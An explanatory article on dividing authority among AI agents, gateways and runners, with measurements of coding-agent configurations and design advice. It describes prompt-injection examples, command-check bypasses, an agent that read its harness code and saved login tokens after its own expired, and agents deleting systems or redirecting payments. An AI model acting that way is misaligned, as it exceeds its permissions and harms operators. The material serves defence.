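# Defence in depth for AI agent systems: dividing authority between agent, gateway and runner

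## The agent, the gateway, the runner and the authority each holds

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that chooses actions and asks other software to carry them out. Companies use agents to deploy code, answer customers, pay invoices and manage cloud servers. An agent with the power to do these jobs can also make mistakes or act for an attacker. A standard protection in computer security is defence in depth, which uses several independent controls so that one failure does not become a disaster. In agent systems, this often means dividing the work so that the agent requests an action, a gateway decides whether to allow it, and a runner carries it out. The designers try to give none of the three enough authority to cause serious damage alone. Authority here means the power to affect a protected resource by any route the system leaves open, including a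 forgotten password in a configuration file.

### One request, followed through

Suppose an online shop's checkout page keeps timing out, and an engineer asks the company's deployment agent to fix it. The agent reads the engineer's ticket, the server's logs and the configuration files, and concludes that the server allows too few database connections. It asks to raise the limit from 100 to 200 on one production server, which serves real customers.

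The agent should have the least power of the three components, even though it has the most context. It can compose any request, but its only credential (a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission) works only at the gateway, so the production server would reject it. That credential and recorded attributes, such as the agent's role and the engineer it is working for, make up the agent identity, which other systems use to recognise this particular agent and the party it acts for.

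The gateway is the service that receives the request and allows, refuses or escalates it. (A "model gateway" is a different service, which routes calls to language models and stores provider keys.) The gateway has the request, the agent's identity and the company's rules, but usually not the ticket or the logs, so it cannot judge whether 200 is a sensible number. It can check that this agent may change this setting on this server at this hour, and it can hold the request until a named person agrees. It issues approvals but has no login for the server.

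The runner is the execution environment that carries out the approved action. It is the only component that accesses the server, but it does not decide what to do there. It starts up for this one job, receives the approved change and a credential that grants access to one server for a few minutes, edits the setting, reports the result and shuts down. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits what code in the runner can read, write or contact. An egress control limits the outside destinations to which that code can send data.

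The principle behind this arrangement is that no component, whether agent, gateway or runner, should have "enough authority on its own to cause damage", as Debnath puts it in InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* (2026), an article with a small reference implementation. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the runner above has a working login to a production server, if only for minutes, and a fault in the runner could break that server. Real systems can aim to prevent any component from causing *serious* damage on its own, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as serious. For a company with forty servers, one misconfigured machine means an afternoon of disruption, while losing the customer database may end the business.

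### Three older ideas

Debnath classifies the principle as defence in depth, but it combines three ideas, all older than AI agents. A system can have any one of them without the others.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines defence in depth in its glossary as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), a guide on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, applies this strategy to a manipulated agent. It places defences at the input filter, at the point where software assembles the model's context, in the model's own conditioning, at the broker that handles tool calls, at the confirmation of each action and in monitoring. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them.

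Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed it as one of eight design principles, chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. A calendar bot breaks the rule if it can open everyone's meetings but needs only those of the user asking.

Separation of duties requires two or more parties for a sensitive action, so that none can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organisations or people can keep the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear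 weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Clark and Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), introduced the accountants' form of the idea. A company splits a purchase into ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and authorising payment, and gives the steps to different people so that fraud requires a conspiracy.

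A system can have several barriers and still leave all the authority with one party. Suppose the shop gives its deployment agent an administrator login for every server, and adds a filter for malicious text, a second model that reviews each command, and a blocklist of destructive commands. If we assume, generously, that each barrier misses one attack in ten and that the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. An attacker who can try a thousand times then has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one success gives access to everything the administrator login can reach. A fourth barrier would make a successful attack less likely but would not reduce the damage it could do.

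Not all the layers vendors describe limit an agent's authority. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* sorts protections into four layers: the model, the safety system around it (content filters, guardrails, logging), the application, and "positioning", which covers how the product explains itself to users. Only the application layer determines what the agent may do, so a company could work hard on the other three and still run an all-powerful agent. Microsoft itself warns against the "everything agent" with many tools and broad permissions, and concedes that a strong safety system cannot make up for unlimited scope.

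The other two ideas also fall short on their own. An agent whose job is to delete expired databases needs the power to delete databases, so it can satisfy least privilege and still delete a live one without anyone's help. A rule that two engineers must approve every production change achieves little if the agent also has a login that works without their approval. Saltzer and Schroeder address that gap with a separate principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. A gateway that the agent can bypass violates this principle. One way to test a design is to look for its minimal sufficient coalitions, the groups of parties that can bring about an outcome together but could not if any one were removed.

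### Why agents make this pressing

Deployment scripts have held production credentials for decades, but somebody wrote down in advance what each script would do, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security chiefs, compares an employee, a conventional program and an agent processing the same invoices. During the work, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks a manager. The program stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with processing invoices, and pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, every technical check passes and the company enters a contract that nobody authorised.

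An agent can also be redirected by prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

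The comparison in that title explains why better engineering has not solved the problem. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command beforehand so that the database treats whatever the user types only as data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from a single stream of text that contains both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training the model to give priority to instructions or by marking which passages are data. David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection, and recommends ordinary, deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

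The shop's agent is exposed in this way because it reads server logs, and many web servers log whatever browser name a visitor's software supplies. Someone without an account can therefore get text to an agent that works on production systems.

### What counts as compromise

A component is compromised when an attacker, or a model acting against its operator's intent, controls it. This deliberately broad definition covers roughly the same cases as Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase about accident, deception and breach of trust, which here correspond to error, prompt injection, and theft or betrayal.

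Theft means someone has copied the agent's credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the usual causes: organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents, or protect them poorly. A thief can use the key from another machine, where the agent's instructions and filters do not apply.

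An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. In Debnath's InfoQ example, an agent told to cut cloud costs finds a group of servers with no traffic and shuts them down. The servers were the standby region, which is idle unless the main region fails, so the damage appears only when that happens.

Something like this seems to have happened at Amazon in December 2025, though accounts differ. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Amazon's coding tool Kiro decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval normally required for such a change. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened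 with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false.

In both accounts, an operator had more access than the job needed, which matters more for the division of authority than whether the AI was to blame. Amazon later added safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which is separation of duties.

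Theft, injection and error need different preventive measures, but in all three cases the gateway receives much the same well-formed request from an agent it recognises. It therefore has to limit the harm without information about which of the three occurred.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a timesharing company. Customers there shared a compiler that collected usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission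 to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Nobody had stolen a password, and the access check worked as designed. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a given write should use. Checking for the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

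He prefers capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to the object named on them. The customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler writes to whatever the ticket designates. A customer without a ticket for the billing file can't direct the output there, so the trick fails without any rule about file names.

Agents reproduce the Tymshare accident with higher stakes. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records these as normal actions by a trusted agent. In another scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent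 to install a security patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system, even though the insider is outside the IT group that should be able to order this.

David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy could repair the compiler because its two authorities were distinct and a better design could keep them apart. A model can't reliably distinguish the operator's wishes from the text of a log file. That is a strong reason to give the agent no authority over the server that someone else could misuse. The same problem then arises at the runner, which is also a deputy. A runner with a permanent administrator login that executes any job in its queue is as easy to confuse as the compiler was. Hardy's remedy can be applied here by giving the runner a credential that works only for one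 server and one approved change.

### Three measures of exposure

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can produce before a person or system independent of it must make a decision.

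The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message limits what the agent can send, but sensitive records it has already read may still leak through another permitted path. So what the agent can reach matters even when the final action is well guarded. Reading can be impossible to undo, though many permission schemes treat it as harmless.

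Here are the measures for the shop's deployment agent, first with the administrator login and then with the work divided:

| Measure | Agent with an administrator login | Agent behind a gateway and runner |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Tickets, code, logs, every production server and the data on it, and any address those servers can contact | Tickets, code and logs, any address the agent's own machine can contact, and whatever changes the gateway will consider |
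| Effective blast radius | Anything on those servers that the filters fail to protect | Leaks of what the agent has read, and harmful changes that the rules happen to allow |
| Maximum completed effect | Deletion of the shop's production data | A submitted request, plus disclosure of tickets, code or logs if the agent can send data out |

The right-hand column depends heavily on how the company writes the gateway's rules. If the gateway automatically allows any change to a connection limit, a line planted in the logs could lead the agent to request a limit of zero, and the checkout would go down with no further decision by anyone. The maximum completed effect is then an outage. A rule that allows values between 50 and 400 and sends everything else to an engineer would reduce that maximum effect.

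The same questions apply to the other two components. In the design above, a compromised runner can damage one server until its credential expires. The gateway is harder to assess because it holds no login. If the runner obtains credentials for any job the gateway approves and carries out that job without its own checks, whoever controls the gateway controls every server the runner can reach.

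## How to tell whether authority is really divided

We can test whether any component, such as the gateway just described, can do serious damage alone by picking a harmful outcome, such as the deletion of the customer database, and listing the smallest groups of parties that could bring it about. A party is any person or component that can act, or whose consent the action needs. These groups are the minimal sufficient coalitions described earlier, so if any member is removed, the others cannot bring about the outcome. If any group has only one member, authority over that outcome is not divided.

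One such group is enough to fail the test, because attackers can choose their route. For example, two engineers may have to approve the agent's database deletions, while an old maintenance account can delete databases directly. The list then contains a group of three (the agent and both engineers) and a group of one (the maintenance account).

### Three banks and three measures

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a set of measurements. It calls the parties principals and introduces the idea with the example of a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome is the money arriving in the client's account, and requesting and approving the payment are only steps towards it.

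| Bank | What the staff can do | Smallest groups that can pay the client |
|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler has no access to payments | None |
| B | The case handler can pay directly | Case handler |
| C | The case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one | Case handler with payment reviewer |

Bank B can do something that bank A cannot. Bank C can do exactly what bank B can, but the case handler can no longer do it alone. Putting all three on one scale from locked down to open would hide the difference between taking a power away and requiring two people to use it.

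Agent systems can produce far more than one outcome, so Chen and colleagues draw up a fixed list of N outcomes and calculate three measures for each configuration, meaning each combination of settings. System Authority is the share of the list that the system can achieve at all:

v = (number of reachable outcomes) / N

Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group. For each reachable outcome x, m(x) is the number of parties in the smallest group that can achieve it, and

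m = (sum of m(x) over the reachable outcomes) / (number of reachable outcomes)

If payment is the only outcome on the list, bank A has v = 0 and no value for m, bank B has v = 1 and m = 1, and bank C has v = 1 and m = 2. An agent system may start helper agents while it runs, which changes who is present, so the calculation covers every state the settings allow. The smallest group in any of those states determines m(x).

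Principal Authority measures how much one party p can do:

a(p) = (1/N) × (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all N outcomes)

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes p. A party scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 for one it can achieve only with one other party, and 0 for one where no coalition needs it, so joining a party that could have acted alone adds nothing to its score.

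Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called Ask for approval, in which the user confirms certain actions. Of 599 outcomes, the agent can achieve 318 alone and 279 together with the user, and 2 are out of reach. The agent's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. The user gets credit only for the shared outcomes, so the user's score is (279/2)/599 = 0.233.

These scores need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose A can achieve an outcome alone, and B and C can also achieve it together. A scores 1, and B and C score 1/2 each. The Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory for dividing credit among players, would give A only 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, because it averages how much each player adds across all the orders in which they could join. The AuthorityLens convention seems better for security, because an attacker who takes over A can achieve the outcome whether or not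 B and C could also achieve it.

### Three coding agents in thirteen configurations

Agent-599, the list of 599 outcomes, covers files, running programs, networks, user accounts, software releases, databases and business applications. Each entry specifies a result, regardless of the tool or command used. Deleting a PostgreSQL database counts only if the database is gone and a separate control database is intact. Reading a credential from a .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, counts only if the agent obtains the value and not just the file's name.

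Chen and colleagues applied the list to 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, which all write and run code on a user's computer. They read the source code of pinned versions and carried out the operations in simulated environments with synthetic credentials. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show whose consent each outcome needs, but not how readily a reviewer would give it.

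| Configuration | Needs one party | Needs two | Needs three | Out of reach | v | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, and Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, and OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
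| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Despite its name, Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 that Codex can already reach in Ask mode: changing an account's password and activating a group membership, both within an existing session. The main difference is that the agent alone can achieve 53 per cent of the list in Ask mode and all of it in Full Access, including the database deletion and the credential read. A user who switches to Full Access to save time gives up a veto over 279 outcomes.

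In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent normally cannot change files with the built-in editor. Plan mode still allows the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, each involving only one party. The agent can still use the shell, the command line from which it can run other programs, and many of those programs can change files. It can also hand work to a helper agent that has editing rights. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

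Gemini's optional model review adds a second model, Conseca, which must approve most actions. In Default mode, the review raises m from 1.857 to 2.837 and leaves v unchanged, and 473 outcomes now require the agent, Conseca and the user. The agent can still achieve eleven outcomes alone because they finish before the review. Yolo mode requires the user's confirmation for only seven outcomes, and there the review raises m from 1.013 to 1.993.

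That last number could easily mislead a buyer, because the measure counts the parties without recording what they are. Yolo with model review scores higher than Default without it (1.993 against 1.857), although a person confirms 473 outcomes in Default and only seven in Yolo. Codex is a starker example, since Ask and Auto have identical scores even though the reviewer is a human in one and a language model in the other.

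### An extra agent that can act, and an extra party that must

Adding another agent to a system can lead to authority replication or authority separation. In replication, the new agent can achieve an outcome alone, as the first one could. In separation, the outcome now needs the new agent as well. If bank B hires a second case handler who can also pay directly, there are two groups of one, m stays at 1, and a thief has two people to choose from. If it hires a payment reviewer and removes the case handler's direct access, there is one group of two.

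Helper agents mostly have the same authority as the main agent. When Codex starts additional assistants, each has the same Principal Authority as the original, 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant for looking around a codebase, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's helpers vary more. The Generalist matches the main agent wherever it is available, the Investigator can achieve only 69 reading outcomes when model review is off, and CLI Help can achieve none of the listed outcomes.

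A replicated agent can also undo a separation that exists elsewhere. OpenCode's main agent needs the user's approval to open a .env file with the built-in file reader, but the Explore agent has standing permission to open it. Someone who examined only the main agent would find a two-party rule, even though the whole configuration lets one party read the file. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites an industry analysis's broader warning that separation of duties degenerates when agents can route approvals through one another.

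Reviewers can have authority of their own. In Codex's Auto mode, a separate model called the Guardian replaces the user as reviewer. Reviewing 279 outcomes would give it a score of 0.233, the same as the user's, but it scores 0.457 because it can achieve another 134 outcomes alone. The Guardian runs under a read-only permission profile, and 104 of those 134 outcomes are reads. Most of the other 30 change something, such as terminal settings. In one case, the Guardian discarded pending changes to a database through a connection that was already open. The profile restricts file writes but does not cover everything else the Guardian can reach. A company that adds a reviewer should run the test on the reviewer as well.

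### Checks on requests and limits on resources

A control can change the list of groups by removing a route to an outcome, as Gemini's Plan mode does by removing the shell, or by requiring another party on every short route that remains. A control that does neither does not change how authority is divided.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish checks on requests from limits on resources. A check on requests allows or blocks what the agent asks for. A limit on resources restricts what running code can reach, however the agent phrased its request. The gateway checks requests, while the runner's sandbox and narrow credential limit what the code can reach.

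Command checks are often weak. Chen and colleagues got deletion commands past the checks in Codex and OpenCode. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the ShellSieve project found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands to be fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

The consequences of a failed command check depended on whether the system also had a sandbox. Chen and colleagues compared eight deletions, five inside the project folder and three outside it. Codex has both a command check and a sandbox in its Ask and Auto modes. When the check failed, the agent could delete files inside the folder without a reviewer, but the sandbox still blocked deletions outside it, so those still needed approval from the user or the Guardian. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, so the same kind of failure let one agent delete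 files outside the folder without the user approval that the ordinary command would have required.

This is a good argument for having a runner. If the gateway's check fails and the runner is free to do anything, the gateway no longer limits what the agent can do, and nobody notices. Request checks are still worth having, because a sandbox cannot establish whether a deletion was part of the job or whether an engineer approved it. But a company should expect some bad requests to get through, and ask what those requests could do next.

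### What the counts can hide

Because the analysts have to find the routes themselves, they can miss one, and a missed route makes a system look safer than it is. Since a missed route can only add ways of achieving an outcome, the true v is at least as high as the measured value, and the true m(x) for any outcome already known to be reachable is at most the measured one. A finding that one party can achieve an outcome therefore deserves more trust than a finding that two are needed, because the first is backed by a demonstration and the second means only that nobody has found a way for one party to do it among the routes examined. The measured Principal Authority can be too high or too low, since a new route may raise one party's score and make another party unnecessary.

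The averages also give every outcome equal weight, so changing a terminal's tab spacing counts as much as deleting a database. A configuration could have a high m because it requires approval for hundreds of trivial operations, while one party can still perform the five that would ruin the company. Chen and colleagues say that users can assign their own weights, but a company assessing its own system would probably do better to skip the average, choose the few outcomes it fears most, and list the groups for each.

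A careless reviewer adds as much to m as a careful one. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure does not prove that users have stopped reading, but it suggests that approval can become a habit. The value of m would be the same if users approved everything unread, or if two model reviewers shared a weakness that let one attack fool both.

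Counting parties can overstate how divided authority is when one person could control several of them. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, apply the same smallest-group test to what they call trust domains. A trust domain contains everything that one attacker, administrator, key owner or organisation could control. If one administrator can reset the accounts of all three people on an approval panel, the panel satisfies a three-approval rule but counts as only one party in the test.

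They also say the test must include the routes that people use for maintenance, such as updates, password recovery and emergency overrides. Their example is a digital signing appliance. On the normal route, one party sends the command and another, which controls the appliance's checks and signing function, accepts it, so a signature requires both parties. A third party, the update administrator, can install maintenance firmware and produce the signature without either of them. The smallest groups that can produce a signature are therefore the first two parties together and the update administrator alone, so the appliance fails the test.

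Wu and colleagues, who work at the security company Havenlon, applied the method to a model of the company's own protocol. The ordinary route needed five trust domains, but replacing a certificate reduced the number to three. They leave open whether a deployed system might offer a way around the final check. They deserve credit for publishing a result that makes authority in their employer's product look less divided than its normal workflow suggests.

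### Agent, gateway and runner under the test

The number of parties in Debnath's InfoQ layout is not obvious. Chen and colleagues would not count a gateway that only applies fixed rules. They treat Gemini CLI's policy engine as part of the configuration, because no human or model makes a fresh decision there. This way of counting is right for working out who has to take part when all the software works as built. For example, under the shop's rule that allows any connection limit between 50 and 400, an agent that asks for 200 is acting alone.

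Companies divide authority largely because they expect that one day a component will not work as built. A group should therefore contain the parties an attacker would have to control or persuade if everything outside the group kept following its own rules. The gateway counts as one of these parties because someone might take it over.

Wu and colleagues offer four questions to ask about a checkpoint such as the shop's gateway. Can another party change its rules? Can another party satisfy it alone, for instance because the agent fills in every field that the gateway checks? Can another party disable it? Can another party bypass it, perhaps with a password left in a configuration file? If the answer to any of these is yes, the gateway is not an independent barrier against that party.

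The table below applies the test to three versions of the shop's system and two outcomes: deletion of the production database and a leak of its password to an outside address. In the first two versions, the password is in a configuration file that the agent reads for its work, and both the agent and any runner can contact the internet.

| Design | Smallest groups that can delete the database | Smallest groups that can leak its password |
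|---|---|---|
| The agent has an administrator login | Agent | Agent |
| The gateway asks an engineer before any deletion, and the runner does whatever the gateway approves, using a login for the whole server | Agent with engineer; gateway; runner | Agent; gateway; runner |
| A separate credential service holds the password, verifies the engineer's approval itself and issues a login for the approved operation only; the agent and runner cannot send data outside | Agent with engineer; gateway with engineer; credential service | Credential service, if it can send data outside |

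With a gateway and a runner that trusts it, the agent can no longer delete the database alone, but two other components can. A compromised gateway can order the deletion without asking the engineer, and a compromised runner can use its login during any routine job. By a simple count the shop is worse off, because it now has two groups of one instead of one. The change may still be worthwhile, because the agent reads tickets and server logs that contain text from strangers. The gateway and the runner can do their jobs with far less of that text, so they should be harder for an attacker to take over. The test lists the ways a disaster could happen, but the company still has to judge how likely each one is.

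The same purchase does nothing to stop a compromised agent from leaking the password. The agent opens the configuration file in the course of its work and sends the password to an outside address. It never makes a request, so the gateway has nothing to refuse. Wu and colleagues recommend analysing each consequential step of a compound operation separately, which here means the read and the send. The shop can keep the password out of the files the agent reads, or put an egress control on the agent's machine. Either measure would block this route without involving approvals.

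The version with a credential service is much better, but it still contains a group of one. Whoever controls the service can issue a login for any operation, including a deletion. Wu and colleagues accept that such a concentration can be a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a system available. Some component has to be able to grant access to the database, so the shop cannot eliminate this power, but it can choose where to put it. A small service is a better place than the agent if it runs no language model, reads no tickets and has few administrators. If one platform engineer can change the code of the gateway, the runner and the credential service, that engineer is a group of one for both outcomes, and so is anyone who steals the engineer's laptop while it is logged in.

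## The agent: requesting actions without the power to perform them

Because the agent reads so much text from strangers, a safe design gives it only what it needs to compose a request: an identity, a list of the requests it may make, and the data for its task. The agent has no login to any server.

The agent should also have no way to change its policy or logs, because it could otherwise permit itself anything or erase the evidence. Sometimes an agent can get around its limits just by reading the control software. Microsoft describes such a case in an account of its first year running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its harness (the software that turns a model's output into actions) and worked out how the harness logged in. It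 then asked a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting tokens for reuse. Microsoft has since moved the code that the model writes into a separate virtual machine, away from the harness and its credentials.

### From a tool list to a submitted request

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the rules for doing so.

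Suppose the shop's gateway offers a tool named `set_connection_limit`. The agent's software first sends the gateway a `tools/list` message. The gateway replies with each tool's name, a description for the model to read, and a schema, which specifies a request's fields and the type of value each accepts. The schema for `set_connection_limit` has two fields: `server`, which accepts only names from a fixed list, and `limit`, which accepts only a whole number. The gateway may leave out tools that the agent's credential does not cover.

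The model picks the tool and fills in `checkout-3` and `200`. The agent's software sends these in a `tools/call` message, which the gateway rejects if a field is missing or has the wrong type of value. In Debnath's code for InfoQ, the tool, `apply_infra`, applies a prepared plan for changing infrastructure. The agent supplies the plan's location and hash (a fingerprint computed from the plan's contents) and the target environment, but not its own name. The gateway takes the agent's name from the credential sent with the request, so a hijacked agent cannot impersonate a more trusted one by supplying a different name. If the policy allows the request, the agent gets a job number, and the change happens elsewhere.

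Some tools return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, for the agent to use in later calls. The MCP specification warns that, where callers must authenticate, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability". The server should therefore check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

### Why a shell command is harder to rule on

The agent could make the same change with a shell command such as `sed -i 's/100/200/' db.conf`, which replaces 100 with 200 in the configuration file. If another line sets a timeout of 1000 milliseconds, the command changes that to 2000 as well. A gateway that receives only the command can't detect this, because the effect depends on a file it has not read. It can approve or reject the typed request just by comparing a server name and a number with its rules.

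Most commands agents write are more complicated than this one. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave two language models office tasks and varied the tools. When the models had only a shell, 94 to 97 per cent of their calls used features such as pipes, loops, substitution or several lines of code. Substitution inserts the output of one command into the text of another, so a gateway would have to decide whether to allow the second command before its full text exists.

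However, on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher with only a shell than with only typed tools. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, the gap was 4.8 to 7.4 points. Mak and colleagues built the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, so a better catalogue might narrow the gap there. They recommend the shell where a company can isolate it, and programs restricted to a fixed catalogue of tools where security policy requires one. An agent in a divided system can use a shell in a sandbox without production credentials to search logs and try out ideas, and typed requests to change real servers.

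A single loosely defined field can make a typed request too broad. The MCP specification gives the example of a tool called `execute_sql`, which has one field for a region and another for a database query. The schema requires only that the query be text, so it allows a command to delete every table. One broad tool can also undo the limits on all the narrow ones, as the shell did in OpenCode's Plan mode. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent whose developers had blocked direct file deletion but left the shell unrestricted.

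### A valid identity and the wrong task

The gateway also has to know who is asking. OpenAI's guide for security chiefs recommends that companies build an agent's identity from several facets instead of relying on a single credential. For the shop's agent, they might look like this:

| Facet | What it establishes | The shop's deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory, or "bill of materials" | Which software makes up the agent and where it came from | The approved release, with its model and libraries |
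| Runtime identity | Which running copy is doing the work | The copy in one particular container |
| Task | What the work is for, its limits, and who asked for it | Fix the timeouts on `checkout-3`, for the engineer who opened the ticket |
| Client and session | Which program the request came through, and during which period of work | The engineer's chat tool, this afternoon |

The guide warns that "a runtime credential is not task authority". Suppose a line planted in the server logs leads the agent to request a lower connection limit on the payroll database. The agent is running the approved release with a genuine credential and an open session, and on other days it does manage that database. The gateway can detect the problem only from the task facet, and only because that facet names `checkout-3`. If the task record said "fix the timeouts", the gateway would have nothing to compare the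 request with.

Somebody has to write down the limits of each task before the work starts, and it should not be the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) points out that an injection that corrupts a request could also corrupt limits that the model wrote for itself.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to expose to the model, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's income, and a fixed model output that named an attacker's account. The account number was well formed, so LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, which sent the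 income to the attacker.

This is the confused deputy problem again, since the application holds the payment key and a stranger chooses where the money goes. Limiting the agent to one tool would not help, because the agent was using the right tool. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this a within-tool attack and ties individual values, such as the payee, to the user's original request.

Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call after comparing the account with a list that the operator keeps outside the model's reach. It also blocked 48 hand-made attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model made over 40 rounds. Such checks are easy to get wrong. An earlier version rejected only amounts above the ceiling, so it accepted the special value NaN ("not a number"), which never counts as above anything. Mellafe Zuvic both built ScopeGate and ran these tests.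 The audit found a gap in the toolkits' default settings, which a developer can fill, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that it is a vulnerability. The gap matters most for companies that choose cheap models. In a companion test, low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for flagship models.

### When one program plays all three parts

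Many people run agents that have no separate gateway or runner. OpenClaw, for example, is installed on the user's own computer, where it can use the shell, the browser, files and stored passwords. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every stage of such an agent runs with the same privileges on the host machine. The stages include the code that builds the prompt, the code that parses the model's reply, the tool dispatcher and the permission gate. A fault in any of them can therefore expose everything the user can reach. This describes the architecture, and the paper did not measure it across a set of agents.

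They did count security flaws in OpenClaw. They collected all 602 advisories (public notices of a flaw) that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 whose vulnerable code they could recover in a form their tools could scan. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group was 77 flaws that let someone bypass authorisation. Another 31 let someone reach files outside the permitted folder, 30 allowed command injection, and 16 came from incomplete lists of forbidden items.

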